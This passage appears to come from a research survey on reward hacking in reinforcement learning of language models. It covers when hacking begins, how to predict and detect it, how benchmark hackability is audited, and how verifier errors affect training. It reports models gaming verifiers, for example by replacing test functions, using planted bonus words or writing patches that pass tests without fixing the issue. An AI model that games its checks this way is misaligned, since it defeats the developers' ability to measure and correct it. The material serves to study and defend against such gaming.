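With a bonus of 0.5, the three gap thresholds correspond to hack rates of 16%, 20% and 24%, which the run reaches at steps 117, 123 and 127. We assume that exploits already make up over 30% of the top-scoring answers by then, so only the gap matters.

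| Study | Definition of onset | Onset in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Share of exploits at least five points above its starting value at two consecutive checks, ten steps apart | Step 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward gap and share of top-scoring answers both above their thresholds | Step 117 (range 117 to 127) |
| Deng and colleagues | At least half of all attempts are hacks | Step 150 |

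If the run had stopped at step 140, it would have had an onset under the first two definitions but not the third. The choice of definition matters less when hacking spreads quickly. In the compounding example at the start of this section, onset would be at step 150 under the first definition and step 159 under the third.

The studies also count different things as hacks. Lyu and colleagues define an exploit as a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Deng and colleagues also count attempts that interfere with the tests, even if they earn no reward or the solution is correct. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of loophole, 79% of a trained model's answers were successful hacks, and another 14% were correct solutions that also replaced the test function. The hack rate at the end of that run was therefore 79% or about 93%, depending on the definition.

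One half is a natural threshold because the variance of an all-or-nothing reward is highest when half of the attempts earn it, which gives GRPO the strongest signal to act on. Prime Intellect confirmed this in its runs with a hidden bonus for the word "silver", where the variance of the bonus peaked within two steps of the word appearing in half of the outputs. But a developer who waits for this threshold gets almost no warning, since the word went from nearly absent to appearing in half of the outputs in about 20 steps.

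### Predicting the onset of a run

Deng and colleagues tried to predict the onset of hacking before a training run begins, using data from 325 runs with two Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of these runs, the loophole is that the policy can replace the function that tests its solution. The prompt includes the function's name but not its code. In the other 20 runs, the policy can earn the reward by passing only the example tests in the prompt.

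They call the combination of a starting policy, an ordering of problems and settings such as the learning rate a *recipe*. Their simulator predicts how a recipe will behave without training a language model. For each problem it keeps three probabilities: that an attempt is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is neither. A simulated run works as follows:

1. Samples from the starting policy give the initial probabilities for each problem.
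2. At each step, the simulator takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws random outcomes for the chosen number of attempts.
3. It gives each simulated attempt an advantage relative to the others on the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the current batch. Coefficients fitted to real runs determine how much rewarding a hack or a correct solution on one problem affects behaviour on the others.
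5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run and records the onset.

Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onset dates. In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the coefficients to ten runs of the small model, all with the same random ordering of problems. They then predicted when hacking would begin under eight recipes for the larger model, and compared the predictions for each recipe with ten real runs that they had not used for fitting. For comparison, they also used five of those ten runs to predict the other five.

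| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for errors in predicting early onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The second column shows how much chance affects onset. Using five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five more runs of the same recipe gave an error of almost a quarter. The simulator can average over many more runs because each takes almost no compute. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, whereas a single run of the larger model took about 49. The rank correlations are less certain because they cover only eight recipes. The simulator has little advantage in the last row, which concerns the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. A developer who wants to stop before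 hacking begins might care more about that step than about the median.

If a run never reaches a hack rate of one half, Deng and colleagues set its onset to the last training step. This is a crude way to handle censoring, but it does not affect the median as long as more than half of the runs reach onset. Otherwise, the recorded median is the length of the run. One of the eight recipes, which has a lower learning rate than the others, has an error of exactly zero under both methods, as would happen if its runs never reached onset. Without that recipe, the average error rises to 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs, so the simulator's error is still less than half as large.

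### What brings onset forward

A policy with a higher starting hack rate can reach onset later than one with a lower rate. Deng and colleagues also found large differences in onset between recipes with the same starting policy, which the starting rate cannot explain. Exposure can still predict onset, as it did for Lyu and colleagues, who measured each loophole separately and kept the training settings fixed. A single hack rate for the whole policy combines exploits that spread to other problems with exploits that do not.

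Onset came earlier when the policy made more attempts at each problem. Deng and colleagues point out that more attempts make the policy more likely to find a rare exploit. The GRPO formulas suggest how large the effect might be. At a hack rate of 0.1%, 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain an exploit, compared with 6.2% of groups of 64. If the exploit is the only successful attempt in its group, the update from the larger group is about half the size, so the exploit gets roughly twice as much reinforcement per step. But each step uses four times as many attempts, so onset could come earlier when measured in steps and later when measured in total attempts.

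Hacking also began earlier when the problems were ordered from easy to hard than under many other orderings. Developers often use this ordering because it can help a model learn. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard problems are collected at the end of the run, where correct solutions are rare and compete little with hacks. This agrees with the finding that exploitation of language-model judges became established only on hard problems.

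The simulator can also help a developer choose an ordering. Deng and colleagues designed several by hand and did real training runs with the four that scored best in the simulator. Onset came on average 96.6% later than with four standard orderings: random, easiest first, most hackable first and least hackable first. Accuracy before onset, counting only correct solutions without hacks, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Because easiest first is one of the four standard orderings, the improvement over a random ordering may be smaller. But if many runs with the chosen orderings never reached onset, the true delay is longer than 96.6%.

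The chosen orderings use the same problems and leave the loophole open. Such a delay helps if the developer stops training before hacking begins, but the environment would still be hackable in a longer run.

### Which biases a policy finds early

Wang and colleagues planted biases that all gave the same bonus, yet the onset of hacking ranged from step 68 to step 478. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of health questions. The biases favoured certain words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise, or a rigid three-part format.

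| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset step | Range over 12 threshold pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

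None of the ranges overlap, so the six runs fall in the same order for every pair of thresholds. The other two combinations, friendly phrases on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, never led to hacking during the run.

Wang and colleagues explain the order by how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training. The odds ratio in the table, measured over the first 60 steps, is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For example, if 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. Training reinforces a feature with a high ratio along with the good answers, so the feature becomes more common even before the bonus has much effect. Features with low ratios tend to appear in answers that training discourages.

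Hacking generally began later in runs with lower odds ratios, with one run out of order. But six runs are few, and the odds ratio ignores how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues suspect that two combinations produced no hacking because the features were too rare. The results of Lyu and colleagues also suggest that frequency matters, since it is one of the two factors in exposure. Frequency and the odds ratio could both affect onset, and this experiment does not separate their effects.

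The type of bias also affected how quickly the feature spread after onset. In every run but one, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the original model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The policy may therefore have found the format's loophole at step 301 but exploited it slowly because it could not yet write in that format reliably.

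Earlier onset did not mean a lower final score. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge. The run with friendly phrases reached onset first and ended at 43.2. The self-praise run reached onset almost 400 steps later and ended at 36.1, 6.7 points below the untrained model.

### Detecting onset without a gold check

In ordinary training, a developer rarely has a clean reward to compare with the proxy, so Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to look for the onset in a run's logs, using only the prompts, answers, scores and grading criteria. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy has learned to exploit, and narrows down when the change began. Its estimates for the six runs were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that read a few answers and their reasoning at each of 16 fixed points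 found no hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help.

A model may begin to change before it crosses any threshold. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a precursor to hacking that a model learns from training on a proxy, before hacking becomes visible. The precursor includes the ability to assess whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the proxy will accept it. A model with both abilities could identify the verifier's errors before exploiting them, so its hack rate would understate how close it was to onset.

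### Slow in one coding environment, fast in another

Two experiments with Qwen3 models gave nearly opposite results. In the earlier LeetCode experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts before training. It found the loophole in the test function within 80 to 100 steps of GRPO and was soon using it in most of its answers. EleutherAI trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on its own coding problems, using single and repeated attempts, different mixes of exploits and different settings. These models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

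The larger models were slower to start hacking, so a lack of capability is unlikely to explain the delay. The environments also differ in how many loopholes they have and how widely each one works. In the LeetCode environment, the same trick earns a reward on every problem, so rewarding it on one problem directly makes it more likely on the next. EleutherAI used 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. Some exploits were trivial, but others were hard even for the best open coding models of the time. A policy that learns one exploit gains little on problems with a different verifier unless it also learns a general habit of looking for flaws.

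In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models learned to look for exploits unprompted more readily than Qwen3 models. The training set had 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, and the test problems had 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in under 5%. The Qwen model could find unfamiliar exploits but seldom looked for them unprompted. A policy that seldom looks for exploits could still learn a single trick that works everywhere, as in the LeetCode experiment.

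The experiments also measured hacking differently. EleutherAI tracked the gap between the rewards from its flawed verifiers and from a secure one, and this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the "hacks" in that gap were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed, so deliberate hacking was rarer than the gap suggests. The LeetCode experiment counted only solutions that replaced the test function. The number of loopholes is the most plausible explanation, but it remains untested because no study has changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

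The LeetCode result also limits how far the onset law for exposure generalizes. With 256 attempts per step and a starting hack rate of 0.09%, the policy would earn at most about 0.23 rewards per step from the loophole. Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve would then predict onset at around step 1,200, more than ten times the step at which hacking actually began. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the learning rate, which was 70 times higher in the LeetCode experiment.

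### Task difficulty and instructions during training

Jessica Li's "silver" experiments for Prime Intellect show that the honest task affects when hacking starts, even when the loophole stays the same. The word "silver" spread sooner when the visible rules were almost impossible for the model to satisfy or when it already satisfied them. It spread latest, after 58 to 77 steps, when the visible score started at around 0.7 and could still improve.

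Prime Intellect describes this as competition between rewards. While the model can still raise its visible score, much of each update goes towards the honest task and less towards the bonus. The pattern is simpler without training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, fixed models generally hack more as the games get harder. Honest work and hacking don't compete for updates in a fixed model, and cheating earns no bonus in a game the model would have won anyway.

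A stricter rule can even make hacking start earlier. In one run, Prime Intellect added a rule that no word may contain the letter "v", which conflicts with the exploit because it rules out "silver". But the rule also excludes many ordinary words, so the visible score soon stopped rising and the model began exploiting the bonus anyway. A developer who patches an environment this way might check that the policy can still make progress on the honest task.

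Li also varied the system message. One version told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and another allowed it to optimise for any scoring patterns it found. The table shows the step at which use of "silver" began to rise sharply in each run.

| System message | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
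| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | 51 | not within 100 steps |

The ban made both models hack sooner. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely and that small models do not process the "do not" reliably. If so, the ban made the models more likely to write "silver" before any training, and Prime Intellect could have tested this by comparing the word's frequency under each message at the start. The permissive message had opposite effects on the two models. That difference may be chance, because there is only one reported run for each combination and onset varies a lot between identical runs in the experiments by Deng and colleagues.

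The message banned the topic of metals and did not mention rewards, shortcuts or cheating, although Prime Intellect presents it as an instruction not to hack. The "silver" models had no way to know that the word was an exploit, so the ban could do little to discourage hacking itself. When Hu and colleagues explicitly banned known ways of cheating the tests, their models hacked later and less often. The two results are compatible if a ban affects training both by discouraging a behaviour and by bringing it to mind.

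## What a single cleanliness score hides

A *cleanliness score* is a single number meant to measure how free of loopholes an environment is, such as the share of tasks on which an audit found no exploit. Suppose an auditor runs a model in two environments. In environment A, every task has a loophole, which the model exploits in 1% of its attempts. In environment B, only a tenth of the tasks have a loophole, but the model exploits it in half of its attempts at those tasks. Which environment looks cleaner depends on how many attempts the auditor makes.

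| Attempts per task | Tasks exploited in A | Tasks exploited in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 11 | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

After one attempt per task, B looks five times worse than A. A looks worse from the eleventh attempt on, and six times worse after 100 attempts.

An auditor could instead use the hack rate, which is 1% for A and 5% for B however many attempts the auditor makes, so B always ranks as worse. Neither ranking suits every purpose. In a training run with 256 attempts per step, the model would start with about 13 exploits per step in B and two or three in A, so hacking would probably take hold sooner in B. But the developer can clean up B by deleting a tenth of its tasks, whereas deleting the faulty tasks in A would leave no tasks.

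### Two benchmarks that the audit cannot rank

In June 2026 Rajan reported that 14 of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks (28.6%) accepted a wrong patch, as did 4 of 16 tasks (25%) from R2E-Gym, a set of coding environments built for training. The R2E-Gym sample had 20 tasks, but only 16 gave a usable result. These samples are too small to show which benchmark is cleaner. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from about 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. If the true rates were 28.6% and 25%, an auditor would need random samples of about 2,400 tasks from each benchmark for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks.

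Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume random samples. The SWE-bench tasks were the first 50 in the dataset's order, minus one whose correct fix failed in the test setup. All 49 come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy.

The attacks also differed, as R2E-Gym got only one round, and the June version treated R2E-Gym's 25% rate as a lower bound. Gupta and Joshi give the audit's SWE-bench rate after a single attempt as 18.4%. If that is the fairer comparison, R2E-Gym looks more hackable than SWE-bench, not less.

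In November Rajan revised both figures. Three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks had been passed only with the correct fix, and removing them lowered the rate to 22.4%. On two of the four R2E-Gym tasks, every passing exploit described a strategy that matched the correct fix. The run had stored only excerpts of those exploit files, so nobody could test them. The revised R2E-Gym count is therefore "between 2 and 4 of 16".

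### Nine rates for the same 49 tasks

The November version gives several rates for the same SWE-bench tasks, depending on the attacker, what it could see and what counted as an exploit. Rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs, except where the table pools them.

| Attacker | What makes a task hackable | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A wrong-fix attempt passes the tests, with no further check | 28.6% |
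| Claude Sonnet 4 | A passing patch behaves differently from the correct fix | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A person who read the passing patch called it a hack | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The patch behaves differently on an input that the issue states | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A passing patch behaves differently from the correct fix | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs pooled | The same, in at least one run | 71.4% |
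| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The patch behaves differently on an input that the issue states | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the correct fix | A passing patch behaves differently from the correct fix | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the correct fix | The patch behaves differently on an input that the issue states | 10.2% |

The rate ranges from 8% to 71% on the same tasks and tests. Switching to a stronger model with the same prompt raised it from 22.4% to 57.8%. Hiding the correct fix from the stronger model cut its rate to 32.0%, partly because it then often wrote the correct fix itself.

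The prompt, the model's access to the verifier and the training recipe can also affect hacking, but they do not vary in this table. In *ImpossibleBench*, changing the prompt moved GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. When Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1, the model hacked two of them after reading the tests and none without reading them. Deng and colleagues found that models trained from the same starting policy with different recipes could begin to hack at very different times, so a hacking rate measured before training does not determine when hacking will start.

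The check that decides what counts as an exploit also makes errors. When a second language model reviewed the patches behind SWE-agent-LM-32B without seeing the first model's verdicts, it agreed with 56 of the first model's 60 "wrong" verdicts and judged another 32 patches wrong. The share of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both models must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark whose maintainers had just spent 404 hours repairing it, Rajan confirmed hacks on 23 of 100 tasks. Another 35 tasks had a passing patch that the check could not settle, so the true rate for that attack could be from 23% to 58%.

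### How an average hides the spread

Sonnet 5.5's average hack rate was 57.8%, and the published counts imply that it hacked 21 of the 49 tasks in all three runs, eight in two, six in one and 14 in none. If it had a 58% chance of hacking each task, it would have hacked about nine or ten in all three runs and about four in none. Many tasks are therefore either easy for this attacker or too hard for it. A developer with the full list can start with the 21 tasks it hacked every time.

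A similar list can be useful before training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version adds about a hundred generated tests per problem. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. These counts predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the tests of the 18 worst problems removes about half of the wrongly rewarded attempts. An overall leakage rate would not have identified those 18.

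Combining several measurements in one score creates another difficulty. To choose tasks for repair, Rajan gave each a quality score:

score = 0.35 V + 0.30 (1 − H) + 0.20 F₁ + 0.15 D.

V measures how well the tests separate right patches from wrong ones, H is the share of attacks that pass, F₁ measures how well a language-model judge agrees with the test results, and D measures how learnable the task is for different models. Rajan fixed the weights in advance and kept any task that scored above 0.70 unchanged. If one attack in three succeeds on a task, H lowers its score by only 0.10, so the task could still score 0.90 if the other terms were perfect.

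The score could also rise without much repair. In the June version, an automated loop wrote new tests for 11 tasks, with a language model judging whether each test blocked the exploit. The tasks' average score rose from 0.570 to 0.797. Rajan later ran the tests and found that they had repaired only one of the seven hackable tasks that the judge had reported as repaired. An earlier version of the loop kept new tests even if they rejected the correct fix, and it raised the score to a higher average, 0.816.

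### A minimum report

A report can include these details and still be short. The table gives an example for the SWE-bench Verified audit with Claude Sonnet 5.5, using figures from Rajan.

| Item | Entry for this audit |
|---|---|
| Tasks | First 50 in the dataset's order, minus one; two of 12 projects |
| Probing policy | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Prompt | Pass the tests without solving the issue |
| Information given | The issue, the tests to pass and the first 30 lines of the correct fix |
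| Attempt budget | Up to three patches per task in each of three runs; the audit ran only patches that the model rated at 7 out of 10 or higher for confidence |
| Missing results | 7 to 21 patches per run |
| Gold check | Comparison with the correct fix, first by text and then on 6 to 12 inputs |
| Errors in the gold check | A language model wrote the inputs; no person read the 179 patches that behaved differently |
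| Hackable tasks per run | 28, 29 and 28 of 49; on inputs stated in the issue, 12, 11 and 9 |
| Sampling interval | About 43% to 70% for 28 of 49, if the tasks were a random sample |
| Spread across tasks | 21 hacked in all three runs, 8 in two, 6 in one, 14 in none |
| Correct work rejected | Not measured, apart from the one task left out |
| Training recipe and onset | No training run |

The entry for information given matters because a policy in training would not see the correct fix. Rajan acknowledges this and reports the 32.0% rate for comparison. The spread also shows that the audit establishes little about the 14 tasks where it found no exploit. By the bound for clean attempts, a task with three clean runs could still have up to a 63% chance of being hacked on the next run.

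The row for rejected work is needed because a verifier can score better simply by rejecting more work. A verifier that rejects everything is impossible to hack, and one of Zhong and colleagues' hardened verifiers rejected every honest solution until they relaxed it. Automated repairs carry the same risk. In Rajan's loop, 61.9% of the new tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix.

If a developer trains on the environment, the report also needs measurements from the training run. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the verifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. In one study they cite, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They also recommend recording a gold-check reward beside the training reward.

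The reward curve cannot replace the gold check. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that what a developer observes in ordinary training is not, in general, enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the common name for training against such verifiers. They propose correcting for these errors with additional feedback from audits of whether answers are correct. In their experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

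### The case for a fixed reference attacker

A table with 13 rows is of limited use to someone who has to choose among hundreds of environments. Rajan writes that "curators need one number" before committing compute to training. A buyer comparing two suppliers needs a ranking, and so does an engineer deciding which environment to repair first.

When a measurement depends on its conditions, the usual remedy is to hold them constant. Every environment would face the same *reference attacker*: one model with one prompt, the same information, the same number of attempts and the same gold check. Differences between scores would then come from the environments, apart from sampling error and errors in the check. Such a score can be stable, as with the counts of 28, 29 and 28, and cheap, since three rounds of attacks on the 49 tasks cost about $10 in model fees.

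The proposal addresses much of the complaint about missing conditions, because everybody knows which conditions were used. It doesn't remove the reversal between environments A and B. With a fixed budget of one attempt, A would rank as cleaner for everyone, including a developer about to make thousands of attempts per task. Publishing the score at two budgets, such as one attempt and 100, would show the reversal without making the score much harder to understand.

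Scores from a fixed reference attacker also become outdated as models improve. If Sonnet 4 had been the standard, the SWE-bench tasks would still have a score of 22.4%, although a newer model could hack 57.8% of them. Replacing the attacker keeps the score relevant, but old and new scores are then comparable only if someone also runs the new attacker on the old environments.

The age of the attacker also affects whether its findings apply to other models. Rajan compared how often 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed tasks that the audit had marked as hackable and other tasks of similar difficulty. On the tasks that Sonnet 4 had hacked, the submissions' pass rate was 7.6 percentage points higher, but randomly chosen tasks of matched difficulty gave a gap that large a quarter of the time. On the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked, the gap was 28.6 points, and random choices almost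 never produced one that large.

Much of the larger gap arose because Sonnet 5.5 could hack only tasks whose tests it could pass, and other models tend to pass those tasks too. When Rajan drew the random tasks only from those that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, they matched the gap 9% of the time. For tasks hacked in at least two of the three runs, this fell to 1.4%. Repeated runs with a strong attacker therefore give a buyer some information about other models, but the effect is modest. It also doesn't show that those models cheated, since honest solutions pass the tests too.

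Suppliers might also harden their environments against the known reference attacker. In the hardening experiments, Gemini 3 Flash stopped finding exploits in a verifier that Claude Opus 4.7 then hacked in 61% of attempts.

A score of zero is the easiest to misread. Rajan tested Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results, by giving an agent up to an hour per task to study the grader and try at least three kinds of attack. The agent could not read the tests, and it earned no reward on any of the 61 tasks that finished. Rajan then took correct results for 40 tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as scaling them, adding noise or removing values, and submitted them to the real graders.

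Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to results that were missing the location of the optimum. The attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks and scored zero on each. The agent was looking for shortcuts, whereas the corrupted results tested how much error the graders would accept.

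### Random errors and repeatable loopholes

Another argument for a rough score is that training may tolerate a faulty verifier, so a developer may need to know only that the error rate is low. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) provide the main evidence in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on MBPP with GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the reward, and corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each prompt had a fixed probability of being corrupted, and they inverted every test result for all 16 attempts at a corrupted prompt. They scored the trained models with the uncorrupted tests.

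The table gives the best score that Qwen3 8B reached in each run, averaged over four runs. The model started at 48.7%.

| Chance of inverting a group's results | Tests passed | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | |
| 15% | 89.2% | −0.8 (−2.6 to +1.0) |
| 30% | 88.0% | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.4) |
| 40% | 81.7% | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) |
| 50% | 59.9% | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) |

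Inverting the verifier's results for 15% of groups lowered scores by almost nothing, and inverting them for 30% lowered scores by only two points. This is because inverting a whole group's results in GRPO reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times its clean value. At 15%, the push towards correct answers keeps its direction and 70% of its strength. At 50% it vanishes, apart from a penalty for answers without any code, which Plesner and colleagues left uncorrupted. Inverting the results of individual attempts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, it lowered Qwen3 8B's best score by about four points, compared with one or two for inverting whole groups.

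Unlike a loophole, these errors do not depend on what the policy wrote, and the experiment drew new ones each time a prompt came up. If the verifier inverts 15% of verdicts at random, a correct answer earns the reward 85% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time. The policy cannot raise that 15% by changing its wrong answers, so solving the problem remains the better strategy.

Now suppose the verifier's only mistake is to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, which the policy gives in 1% of attempts. The error rate is 1%, far below 15%. But this answer earns the reward every time, so GRPO makes it more common, and the error rate rises with it and can approach 100%.

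*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of error on sums with decimal numbers. Random errors, at rates up to 50%, delayed learning but barely affected the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. A verifier that accepted wrong answers close to the right one did more harm. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so improving earned the models little extra reward, and they levelled off well below the result of clean training.

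When a verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, the effect depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models mostly opened with the word and kept calculating, and their accuracy levelled off at a lower value. With "python", they began to write code with an invented result, and accuracy collapsed. In another comparison, a verifier that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer caused collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides caused only a plateau, despite its higher error rate. Ranking those two verifiers by error rate would make the more damaging one look cleaner.

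A single score also hides differences between repairs. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes pairs of changes to a verifier that removed equally many errors but led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, over ten random seeds. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that, for the same amount of corruption, a verifier that is too lenient does more damage than one that is too strict.

Plesner and colleagues ran a test in which the errors depended on the answers. They replaced the unit tests with a language model judge that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the experiment doesn't show what the policy was exploiting. The early text of the paper recommended moderate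 accuracy with high precision. The revised conclusion doesn't claim an accuracy threshold or robustness to persistent biases.

Gupta and Joshi also find, across the studies they survey, that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

An error can also be repeatable without becoming a useful trick. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, using five seeds with rewards from the original, leaky tests and five with rewards from the added tests. Unlike random noise, the leaky tests accepted the same wrong program every time. They inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on held-out problems the model trained on them finished only 0.2 points behind, and the upper limit of the preregistered comparison was 0.75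 points. Two other small models also stayed within Zhang's preset margin of 1.5 points.

Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, so the small difference does not mean that the tests were sound. But the share of such programs was at its long-run level from the first steps, and the untrained model was already making the same mistakes. In the largest category of these errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy had no single trick to learn. Zhang limits the result to models of this size and runs of this length.
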